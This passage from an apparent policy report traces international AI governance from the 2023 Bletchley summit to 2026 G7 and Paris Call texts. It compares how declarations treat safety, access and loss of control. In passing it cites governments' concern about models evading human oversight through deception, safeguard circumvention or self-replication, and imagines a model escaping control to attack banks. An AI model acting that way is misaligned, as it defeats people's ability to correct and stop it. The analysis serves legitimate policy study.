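The G7 leaders' growth statement, published the same day, contains hardly any of this. They gave frontier AI most of one paragraph, which ends with quantum technology, in a text largely about energy prices, trade and global imbalances. The paragraph contains three requests about AI:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should "further discuss" AI's "emerging opportunities and potential risks", including in finance, and consider the effects on productivity and jobs. They should involve financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies.
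- The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, should "as appropriate" share more information and identify best practices.
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

None of the requests has a deadline. The leaders did not mention the coalition, common standards for testing models, access to American models or the order that had removed access to two of them. They also did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. They said they were acting because of the "rapid advancement" of frontier models and "recent developments" concerning them, phrases that could refer to Mythos, the American order or both.

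Finance and cyber officials were a natural choice after Mythos, because banks rely on the same software, so a single flaw can affect many of them. On 18 May, almost a month before the order, the Cyber Expert Group had practised for a large cyberattack across several G7 countries. The paragraph therefore looks more like a response to the new cyber capabilities than to the suspension.

Elsewhere in the statement, the leaders promised to reduce "excessive dependencies" and improve supply chain security, but that passage was about "non-market policies", the G7's term for its complaints about China. They also called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions", in a paragraph about energy and farm supplies. The United States, which had restricted exports of software that the other members wanted to use five days earlier, would probably not have accepted the same words about AI.

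*The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) finds that digital promises made up 47 per cent of all the leaders' commitments at Kananaskis and a smaller share at Évian. Bitter argues that the substance of the Évian promises more than made up for this. That assessment is generous, at least for the growth statement, in which the leaders mainly asked officials to keep talking. Bitter also quotes a promise about sharing data, "impartial evaluations" and common methods for assessing AI models, but those words are not in the growth statement. They may come from the leaders' separate declaration on children's safety online. Bertuzzi and colleagues report that AI chatbots and AI-generated sexual abuse images featured prominently in that declaration.

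### Access and independence as a third concern

At Kananaskis the leaders had treated access mainly as a problem for poorer countries. After 12 June the rich countries had the problem themselves.

The suspension could hurt America's allies both economically and in their security. Firms that had built a product or a working routine on Fable 5 lost access to it without warning. Banks and ministries that wanted to check their systems with Mythos 5 lost a means of defence, while their opponents might sooner or later get something similar. The allies therefore had security reasons to use a model that the American government had restricted on security grounds. Such a restriction can protect people from a dangerous model but also leave them less able to defend themselves.

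In Entman's terms, the new frame differs from both older ones. Its problem is that a foreign government can switch off a technology that another country relies on, and its cause is that most leading developers are subject to American law. The G7 members considered two remedies, which were a promise of access from the US government and models of their own.

According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that it was in the interest of both Europe and the United States that Europeans could use the best models, and praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. "We use each other's trusted technology," she said, adding that the two sides' financial systems were connected. But her Commission had just proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies, and had presented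 plans for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that would give Europe its own capacity.

Carney also pursued both remedies. On his way to Évian he said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and in a speech in Dublin he said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies. That plan is compatible with accepting American leadership of a coalition, since a country with an alternative is in a better position to bargain. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian company Cohere, went to the summit hoping to extend its "sovereign AI" partnerships, in which customers own their models and data, to all the G7 countries.

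Bitter sees a paradox in the members wanting both to cooperate with the United States and to depend on it less. As evidence of the second aim, he lists public programmes that together are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, including the EU's InvestAI. These programmes are evidence that the members want independence, but not that the suspension caused them to want it, since the EU announced InvestAI in February 2025, sixteen months before the order. The order gave Europeans a concrete example of an old complaint and spread that complaint to people who had not shared it. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told the Associated Press that countries could find themselves "in an extremely vulnerable position" if they lost access.

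### The "trusted partners" scheme

The leaders' most specific idea for restoring access was a "trusted partners" scheme. According to iTnews, it would let trusted countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions, to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China.

The idea was attractive because it addressed both sides' security concerns. Washington could keep the models away from people it distrusted, and its allies could repair their systems. It would do less for the allies' independence. If the American government decides who counts as trusted, it can also change its mind, so partners would get priority access without any control over it. Access for cyber defence would also not necessarily help an ordinary firm that wanted the model for everyday business.

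Macron said after the summit that he expected progress within weeks on wider access to leading American models. In mid-July, Bitter still described the scheme as a reported initiative. The scheme then seems to have faded from the G7's public work. The digital ministers met again on 20 October in what the Japanese government called a follow-up to Évian, but the agenda covered only AI security and the protection of minors. The detailed account of that meeting by 春夏冬 does not mention access to American models. The United States may instead have made arrangements with individual countries or companies, which would not need a G7 text.

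### Safety returns in September

Canada made the next proposal. On 22 September its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 counterparts that day about an international "technology stability board", according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The board would evaluate AI models before companies released them. Solomon had also discussed AI safety with other G20 countries the previous Friday. He called AI safety a key priority for the government.

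Solomon, the same minister, had promised in June 2025 not to "over-index" on warnings. The Canadian Press connects the talks with worldwide alarm in the preceding weeks over the risks AI poses to humans. No new presidency or election explains the change, since Carney was prime minister and Solomon his minister both times. Events and public opinion evidently moved Canada's position, which fifteen months of G7 meetings had not done.

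Carney had suggested the model for the board a week earlier, when he said that a "technology stability" body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. The Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the large economies. It monitors risks to the financial system and recommends standards, but it cannot force countries to adopt them.

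The analogy is imperfect because the Financial Stability Board works mostly through national regulators that already have legal power over banks, and few countries have a comparable regulator for AI developers. Solomon's proposal also includes examining individual products before they reach the market, which the Financial Stability Board does not do. His proposal is closer to what Altman had asked for in June, though Altman wanted common standards and expert analysis, and the remarks that Axios published do not include a test before every release.

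### Exercises for finance ministers

The finance track produced the first result from the requests made at Évian. G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok on 15 October. The next day Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, announced that the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, as EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reports. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imaginary crisis step by step to find out who would make each decision and where information would fail to reach the people who need it.

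EconoTimes gives two reasons why AI makes such a crisis more likely. It can shorten the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it, leaving banks less time for repairs. Many banks also rely on the same infrastructure or suppliers, so one incident can spread to several of them.

Katayama gave no date for the exercises. The leaders had asked finance officials to discuss opportunities, productivity and jobs as well as risks, but the first plan to emerge covered only risks. This is partly because of who received the request. Central banks and supervisors exist largely to prevent crises, and they have run cyber exercises before.

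### The chair's statement of 20 October

Five days after the Bangkok meeting, France's minister for AI and digital affairs chaired an online meeting of the digital and technology ministers. The OECD and all the G7 members, including the United States, took part. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for the agenda item on minors, so they were not part of the discussion of AI security.

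France then issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier AI models. According to the Japanese communications ministry's provisional translation, which 春夏冬 summarises, the statement opens with AI's "transformative opportunities" in productivity, public services, science and medicine. It divides the risks into two groups. The first comes from the systems themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second comes from malicious people misusing them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

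The G7 digital ministers had already covered misuse and design flaws in AI systems in their May declaration (G7, 2026). "Loss of control" is a much stronger term, because a company can repair a design flaw, but people can no longer correct or stop a system once they lose control of it. France put even this danger under the heading of "security".

The ministers discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. France wrote that members' approaches were converging and that they needed a coordinated way to understand, identify and share information about risks and incidents. France wanted to build on existing work by national institutes, an international network for evaluating advanced AI, technical standards bodies, the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Cooperation with developers would be voluntary.

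The newest idea was a dedicated high-level group. The G7 already has four channels that deal with parts of the subject, which the statement lists in a footnote:

| Existing G7 channel | Who takes part or where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | The digital ministers' track |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies |
| Cyber Expert Group | Cyber experts from financial authorities |
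| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | The foreign ministers' track |

A serious incident with a frontier model could concern all four. For example, if a model escaped its developer's control and attacked banks in several countries, digital officials might understand the model, financial experts might understand the damage, and diplomats might know how to approach the government concerned. The high-level group would connect them, especially when events were moving quickly.

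The group was only one of several ways to improve coordination that, in the French wording, the members "were able to consider". It would also do much less than Solomon's board, because it would coordinate officials, not test models. The other members may have thought the board too ambitious, or France may have proposed the group because it could start without new money or a new institution.

France wrote that the *presidency* recognised AI's opportunities and risks as global, so the text does not commit the other members. The United States attended a discussion that covered loss of control and let the host publish an account of it. This went further than what it had endorsed at Kananaskis, but did not amount to agreeing that the danger is serious.

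### The Paris Call of 9 November

Three weeks later, outside the G7, France found partners for stronger wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) contains the text of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six governments signed it on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Four non-profit organisations, including LawZero, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also signed, as did ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The declaration remains open to further signatures.

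In its chair's statement in October, the French presidency, speaking only for itself, recognised that frontier models cross borders in their development, deployment and impact, and that their opportunities and risks are therefore "inherently global". France reused this sentence almost word for word in November, when six governments and ten companies endorsed it.

The signatories also restored the word "safe" in calling for AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all", a phrase that includes both the older G7 language and the concern about access. They say they aim to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", so wider use of AI is the goal even in a text with safety in its title.

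The promises are more specific than those of the other two texts. Governments, researchers and developers would set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "model misalignment", in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of test methods and results. If companies did this, it would address one of the main complaints about the Hiroshima reports, that nobody can compare them.

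The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Those standards may be demanding in one country and require almost nothing in another. The signatories also promised "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", which the Hiroshima reports lack.

| | Leaders' statement, June | Chair's statement, October | Paris Call, November |
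|---|---|---|---|
| Who stands behind it | All G7 members and three guests | The French presidency | Six governments, ten companies, four non-profits |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | Named as a possible result of unintended behaviour | Named as a priority for evaluation |
| Next step | More discussion by finance and cyber officials | Possibly a high-level group | A common evaluation framework and published results |
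| United States | Agreed to it | Took part in the meeting | Did not sign |

The wording became more explicit about danger as fewer G7 governments backed it. Among the G7 countries, only France and Canada signed the Paris Call. The United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy and Japan did not, and neither did the EU as an institution. Their reasons probably differ. Japan has its own process to promote, and Britain was not avoiding the subject, since Solomon had travelled to London on 13 October to renew a joint programme (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

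All six of the smaller firms that the Associated Press listed for the lunch at Évian signed, including four from countries whose governments did not. These firms have reason to like a French-led text that treats them as equals of OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the American companies at the lunch, Google, Meta and Salesforce are not on the list of signatories. Google's absence is notable because Hassabis had called in June for a common standards body, though one led by the United States. Neither China nor any Chinese company signed.

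The declaration's signatories cited the Hiroshima process, the meeting at Évian and a September meeting of the United Nations Security Council on AI as part of the groundwork. But a framework without the American government and two of the largest developers can't set the standard for frontier AI by itself. Its best chance is for Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft to adopt common methods that their competitors later find convenient to copy.

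### The American presidency of 2027

France's presidency ends in December, so the United States will decide whether the high-level group goes any further. Its record as host of the G20 in 2026 is the best guide to what it may do with the G7. G20 innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, at the start of September and issued a joint statement with three principles on new technologies. In one of them, the ministers asked countries not to introduce regulations that would hinder companies' innovation, including in AI, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026). They expected these technologies to strengthen long-term growth "when deployed in a secure and reliable manner".

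This is close to the language of Kananaskis and suggests another year in which growth comes first. But the ministers met before Solomon and Carney began promoting a stability board, and by the summer American policy had become less hands-off. Axios cites the executive order on voluntary testing and the export controls on Anthropic's models as signs that recent advances had changed the administration's tone.

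An American host could therefore combine a growth statement with a security arrangement among allies. The coalition Amodei and Hassabis proposed would fit the administration's views fairly well, because it would exclude China and leave Washington in charge. The United States joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020 for similar reasons. The other members would want secure access to American models in return, and the order of 12 June gives them reason to ask for a written commitment.

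## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 leaders published the Hiroshima code of conduct, Britain opened a separate summit, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The next three hosts each changed the name. South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit, France held the AI Action Summit in Paris, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Main text | Who endorsed it | United States | China | Most serious danger it names |
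|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | "Catastrophic" harm, including from problems of control |
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None in particular |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Chemical and biological weapons; AI that evades human oversight |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Risks to "information integrity" |
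| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund | Yes | Yes | None |

### Why Britain held its own summit

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces the idea of a global AI summit to 2018, before ChatGPT, when a House of Lords committee proposed holding one in London on the ethical use of AI. In May 2023 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They discussed existential risk, the possibility of AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster, and argued that Britain could lead a summit. Sunak announced one in June and said he wanted to make Britain "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

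Sunak still wanted economic growth from AI. In March his government had published AI plans that put growth ahead of emerging risks, and shortly before the summit he said Britain would not "rush to regulate". A summit let him act on the dangers without first passing a law at home.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) said the summit would concentrate on two risks from frontier AI, which were misuse, for example by someone planning a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control. Officials thought existing processes could better handle misinformation, bias and mass automation, and said the summit should be "complementary and not duplicative" of work such as the Hiroshima AI Process.

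That division of labour was not strict, since the Hiroshima code also covered biological weapons and self-replicating models. Britain also wanted China to take part, which the G7 could not easily offer. The Financial Times reported that Britain had first described the summit as a meeting of "like-minded countries". When Sunak invited China anyway, members of his own party objected. The former prime minister Liz Truss urged him to work with allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). Sunak replied in the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that no AI strategy could be serious "without at least trying to engage all of the world's leading AI powers".

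Ritchie and colleagues report that his team also believed an agreement without China would mean much less. A G7 text could have committed Britain's allies to a view of the danger, but it would have left out the country most likely to compete with the United States in building AI.

### Bletchley Park: agreement on the danger, testing among allies

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, begins with AI's opportunities and then turns to the risks of frontier models. It says these models have potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The harm could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that a model might not do what people want. The participating governments were most concerned about cybersecurity and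 biotechnology, and about models amplifying disinformation.

The governments' commitments were mild compared with the risks they described. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, and each would develop policies suited to its own circumstances. They also recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation and set no limit on what a company may build.

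Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, among them the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Russia did not take part.

In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement from the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The countries were the G7 members plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. China had acknowledged the danger by endorsing the declaration a day earlier, but it was not part of the testing agreement, which Britain made mainly with its allies.

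Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do its share of the testing, but companies were slow to give it access to their models. In April 2024, *Politico* reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed to provide access before release had yet to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). At least some of them later gave the institute better access. Later that year, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told an interviewer that the institute "moves as quickly as a tech startup" once his company gives it a model. The institute was still testing Anthropic's safeguards in 2026.

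The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) also records stronger ideas from participants. Governments might one day require proof that a model is safe before its release, or test it during training. AI in critical infrastructure might need "an infallible off-switch". The participants agreed to return to these proposals at the summits in South Korea and France.

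A few days before the Bletchley summit, the Institute for Government (2023), a British think tank, noted criticism of its "narrow cast list" and "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Participants also disagreed about which risks should come first, and some argued that threats to democracy, human rights and equality were just as urgent. Later hosts could therefore present a wider agenda as a response to criticism of Bletchley.

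### Seoul: the most detailed texts on severe risk

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, called for a "safe, innovative, and inclusive" AI ecosystem and promoted the creation of a Korean safety institute, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. Safety became one of three declared themes, alongside innovation and inclusivity.

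Leaders met by video on the first day. Ten countries and the EU signed their declaration, which appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The signatories were the same governments that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley. They promised support for AI safety institutes and hoped to link them in an international network. The G7 ministers who planned to consult such a network in May 2026 drew on this work.

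Ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement on the second day. India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia signed it, but China again did not. The statement describes severe risks in more detail than any of the summits' other main texts. A model might help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight through "safeguard circumvention, manipulation and deception", or copy and adapt itself without human permission.

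The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the point at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and wanted proposals before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

The same ministers also wrote at length about benefits. They intended to support AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance to "revolutionize productivity", and to help small firms get access to AI resources. Much of the G7's growth agenda already appeared a year before Kananaskis in a text that also described AI deceiving its overseers, so governments could evidently address both subjects together.

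### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The Seoul summit's other major result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On the first day, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, agreed even though China did not sign the summit's declarations.

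The full text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, includes a list of good practices such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and publishing a model's limitations. These closely match eight of the eleven actions in the Hiroshima code. The new part is a procedure for deciding when a model is too dangerous:

1. The company assesses the risks of a model before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
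2. It sets thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately reduces them, and gives specific examples.
3. It explains which safeguards would keep the risk below each threshold.
4. It follows a process, fixed in advance, if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, where no safeguard is enough, it will "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

For instance, a company might decide it could not tolerate a model that gives an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon. It would test each new model for that ability and, if the model had it, add safeguards and test again. If the safeguards failed, the company would have to stop. The Hiroshima code has no equivalent requirement to stop.

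The procedure depends on a threshold that each company sets for itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. There is no penalty for missing the threshold. Each company also promises to explain publicly how it carries out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

Each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already published detailed policies with the main elements of such a framework. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had also published frameworks by the summit, though xAI's was a draft. In total, at least ten of the original 16 signatories had done so. More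 companies joined, bringing the number of signatories to 20, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*.

This is a good result for a voluntary promise with a nine-month deadline. It probably helped that the task was specific and that anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. It is much harder to determine whether a framework would stop a release, and meeting the deadline did not show that.

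### Paris: the public interest comes first

France called its summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI *Action* Summit. According to the statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the summit aimed to "advance the public interest" and narrow digital divides. Participants set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without excessive market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. They launched a platform for AI in the public interest and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use.

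The Paris statement is less specific about harm than the Bletchley Declaration. Its signatories wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" and linked its economic benefits to "Trust and Safety". They called the first two summits "essential" to cooperation on AI safety and noted the companies' commitments. But the only specific danger they named was the risk to information integrity. They did not mention catastrophic harm, weapons, problems of control, or the thresholds that the Seoul ministers had hoped to see before the Paris summit.

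In Entman's terms, the problem had changed from what powerful models might do to who would miss out on their benefits, and the remedy had changed from testing to public investment, open models and help for poorer countries. Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, accepted this framing, as did the EU and the African Union Commission.

The United States and Britain did not sign the Paris summit's statement, and their reasons were almost opposite. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) quotes the British explanation that the statement lacked clarity on global governance and did not "go far enough" on AI's effects on national security. It infers the American reason from Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, which called for more attention to opportunity and warned that European regulation could hold back innovation.

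The British explanation fits the text, which contains nothing about cyberattacks or weapons. It looks weaker in hindsight, because a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains little more on national security. The United States also endorsed that declaration. Britain may have been unwilling to sign in Paris without its closest ally, although its stated objection could have been genuine at the time.

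### New Delhi: a declaration without the word "risk"

India wanted to shift the discussion from building powerful models to using them. Its summit in February 2026 was the first in the series held outside the richer countries, and India hoped to speak for governments that expect to adopt AI made elsewhere. The summit had three themes, called "sutras" (People, Planet and Progress), which were divided among seven working groups, called "chakras". According to Singh and colleagues, about 600,000 people attended, compared with about 150 representatives at Bletchley.

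India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration with a list of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Early reports gave lower figures, such as 88 countries and organisations, so some governments seem to have joined late. The list includes the United States, Britain, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

The signatories devote most of the declaration to spreading AI. They say governments should make it affordable, train people to use it, apply it in science and make it more energy efficient. In one short section, on "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognise "the importance of security in AI systems", along with "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation". They use neither "safe" nor "safety", and the word "risk" does not appear in the declaration.

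The signatories also promised very little. They only "take note" of most of the summit's products, including a charter on access to AI resources and the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a text of about two pages.

Both features help explain the length of the list. The New Delhi declaration omits the Paris statement's references to human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN's planned dialogue on governing AI, and adds one to "respecting national sovereignty". *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the American representative, rejected centralised oversight in his speech at the summit. Nothing in the declaration conflicted with that position, and China and Russia had equally little to object to.

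Singh and colleagues regard the endorsements as a success for India in balancing different approaches, and they are right that no earlier summit had won over so many governments. But 90 countries can agree to take note of a voluntary platform without settling any of their differences, so the number of endorsements is stronger evidence of a mild text than of a consensus on governing AI.

Safety was somewhat more prominent in the preparations than in the declaration. One working group, called "Safe and Trusted AI", proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared collection of methods for testing AI in developing countries. In the declaration, the signatories recognised a "Trusted AI Commons" with tools, benchmarks and good practices, which appears to be the same project under a new name. If so, governments kept some of the work on safety but dropped the word, as they also did in the G7.

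Companies made promises too. Thirteen of them signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among them, with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The companies undertook to do two things:

- **Publish data on use.** They would release anonymous, combined statistics about how people use their systems, so that governments and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity.
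- **Test in more languages.** They would improve their evaluation of models in underrepresented languages and cultural settings.

Neither commitment resembles the Seoul promise to stop work on a model that is too dangerous. The language pledge could still improve safety indirectly, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language its developer rarely tests. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the pledge as the first of its kind and the result of years of research and advocacy.

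Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome did not include them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, was more hopeful. He thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments, and wanted them to lead to binding agreements.

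In New Delhi, Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, warned that governments and hospitals that depend on AI need access to its "turn-on and turn-off button". Four months later, the American order against Anthropic gave the G7 leaders an example of what he meant.

### The International AI Safety Report

As later hosts shifted the summits' focus away from safety, a group of scientists kept writing about it. At Bletchley, the participating countries agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, with a panel of representatives from those countries to advise him. The report was meant to give governments a common body of evidence, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

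An interim version of the *International AI Safety Report* was ready for the Seoul summit, where ministers said they looked forward to the final one. The first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Two shorter updates appeared in between. The report divides AI risks into three groups: malicious use, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and wider effects on society, such as disruption to the labour market. It assesses the evidence but does not recommend particular policies.

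This arrangement protected the report from the bargaining that shapes a declaration. No government had to approve its wording on loss of control, whereas G7 members must approve the wording of their declarations. The scientists could therefore describe a danger that a summit's host preferred to leave out. They could also report disagreement among experts, which diplomats usually cover with vague wording. Because Britain had commissioned the report before the agenda changed, each new host did not have to propose it again.

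This independence weakened the report's link to the summits. The Seoul ministers mentioned the report and resolved to support future ones, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration refers to it. Delegates in both cities had a recent account of the risks, but the texts they agreed on made almost no use of it. Updating the evidence did not keep severe risk on the agenda.

### How far the summits abandoned safety

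The summit declarations, taken alone, strongly support the claim that governments abandoned safety. Singh and colleagues count 15 references to AI safety at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The declarations also named fewer specific dangers over time, and the New Delhi declaration named none. This is stronger evidence than the word count, because a government can write about biological weapons without using the word "safety", as the G7 digital ministers did in 2026.

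The Paris and New Delhi summits also left earlier safety work unfinished. Participants at Bletchley had agreed to return to the idea of proof of safety before release, and ministers in Seoul had planned to set thresholds for severe risk by the Paris summit. The Paris and New Delhi texts contain neither, and the two summits produced no new government promises about severe risk.

| Summit | What it produced on severe risk | What happened to it later |
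|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | The testing agreement, the British institute and the scientific report | All continued, though company access was slow at first |
| Seoul | Company commitments, a planned network of institutes and planned thresholds | At least ten frameworks and a network, but no shared thresholds in later declarations |
| Paris | Praise for the earlier work | No mention in New Delhi |
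| New Delhi | A commons of testing tools | Too recent to judge |

But the safety work continued after the declarations stopped mentioning it. British officials kept testing models, companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, and Bengio's group issued two full reports. None of this depended on the wording agreed in Paris or New Delhi, and much of it took place outside the summits.

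More accurately, the summits stopped adding to the work on severe risk after Seoul. That is still a serious loss. Institutes and scientists can study a danger, and companies can promise to stop at a threshold they choose, but only governments can agree on one that applies to everyone. The summits were also the only series of meetings in which China had already accepted that the danger was real.

Singh and colleagues describe the change more favourably, as a gradual maturing from a focus on existential threats to one on trustworthy AI with wide social benefits. The broader agenda did respond to a real imbalance, since most of the countries in New Delhi will use frontier models without building any. But this did not give them less reason to care about the dangers, because a cyberattack that uses an AI model can hit a country that had no part in developing the model. The governments at Bletchley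 had called many of the risks "inherently international".

### How the series compares with the G7

Every G7 member endorsed the texts from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, and all but two endorsed the Paris statement. The summits differ from the G7 mainly in who else attends and in what happens when a participant disagrees.

A government that dislikes a summit's text can decline to endorse it, so no host had to rewrite a text to satisfy one objector, and the number of endorsers could grow from 29 at Bletchley to 92 in New Delhi. But a long list of endorsers can still lack an important country, as the Paris list lacked the United States. A host that wants both the United States and China to endorse, as India did, has to compromise as the G7 does every year, but with a far wider range of views to reconcile.

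Companies have been more closely involved in the AI summits than in the G7. Their leaders joined the session on testing at Bletchley, and companies signed commitments of their own in Seoul and New Delhi. G7 leaders held no formal session with AI executives until the lunch at Évian. Involving companies can speed up agreement on practical steps, as the frameworks from Seoul show, but it also limits the promises to what the companies are willing to accept.

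The G7 and the AI summits have also influenced each other. At Bletchley, participants expected the Hiroshima code to be a baseline for frontier developers, and in Seoul the leaders promised to support its use. Britain and France each used a summit to pursue interests they also had in the G7. A government's choice of forum may depend on whom it wants to persuade.

The summits' main weakness is a lack of continuity. The G7's priorities also change each year, but its hosts rotate in a fixed order and outside groups track whether members keep their commitments. The summits have neither, so a new host can drop an unfinished task without explaining why, as France did with the thresholds from Seoul. The work that has lasted is what the first two summits delegated to the institutes, the companies and the scientists led by Bengio.

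The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland is not a G7 member, but it endorsed the Bletchley declaration, the Seoul ministers' statement and the texts from Paris and New Delhi, so it has accepted every framing the series has used. Singh and colleagues expect India's emphasis on access and development to be "difficult to walk back". In *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and civil society groups, calls for standardised monitoring of AI and more open ways to test it. Geneva will be the first summit since the worldwide alarm about AI in September 2026, which has already led Canada to emphasise safety again.

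## Development and inclusion: the G20, BRICS and the United Nations

Shortly before the G20 summit of November 2025, the leaders of South Africa, Brazil and Spain warned in an article that Kirton quotes that AI "risks deepening" existing inequalities. They worried about too much wealth and power "in the hands of a few". A government that sees AI this way wants a share of the benefits and a say in the rules, and it can be dissatisfied with statements about growth as well as statements about safety.

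Most governments have had little say in international work on AI so far. Natorski finds that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important work. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a United Nations advisory body examined seven prominent efforts outside the UN and found that 118 countries had joined none of them. Only the G7 members had joined all seven.

### The G20 from Osaka to Rio

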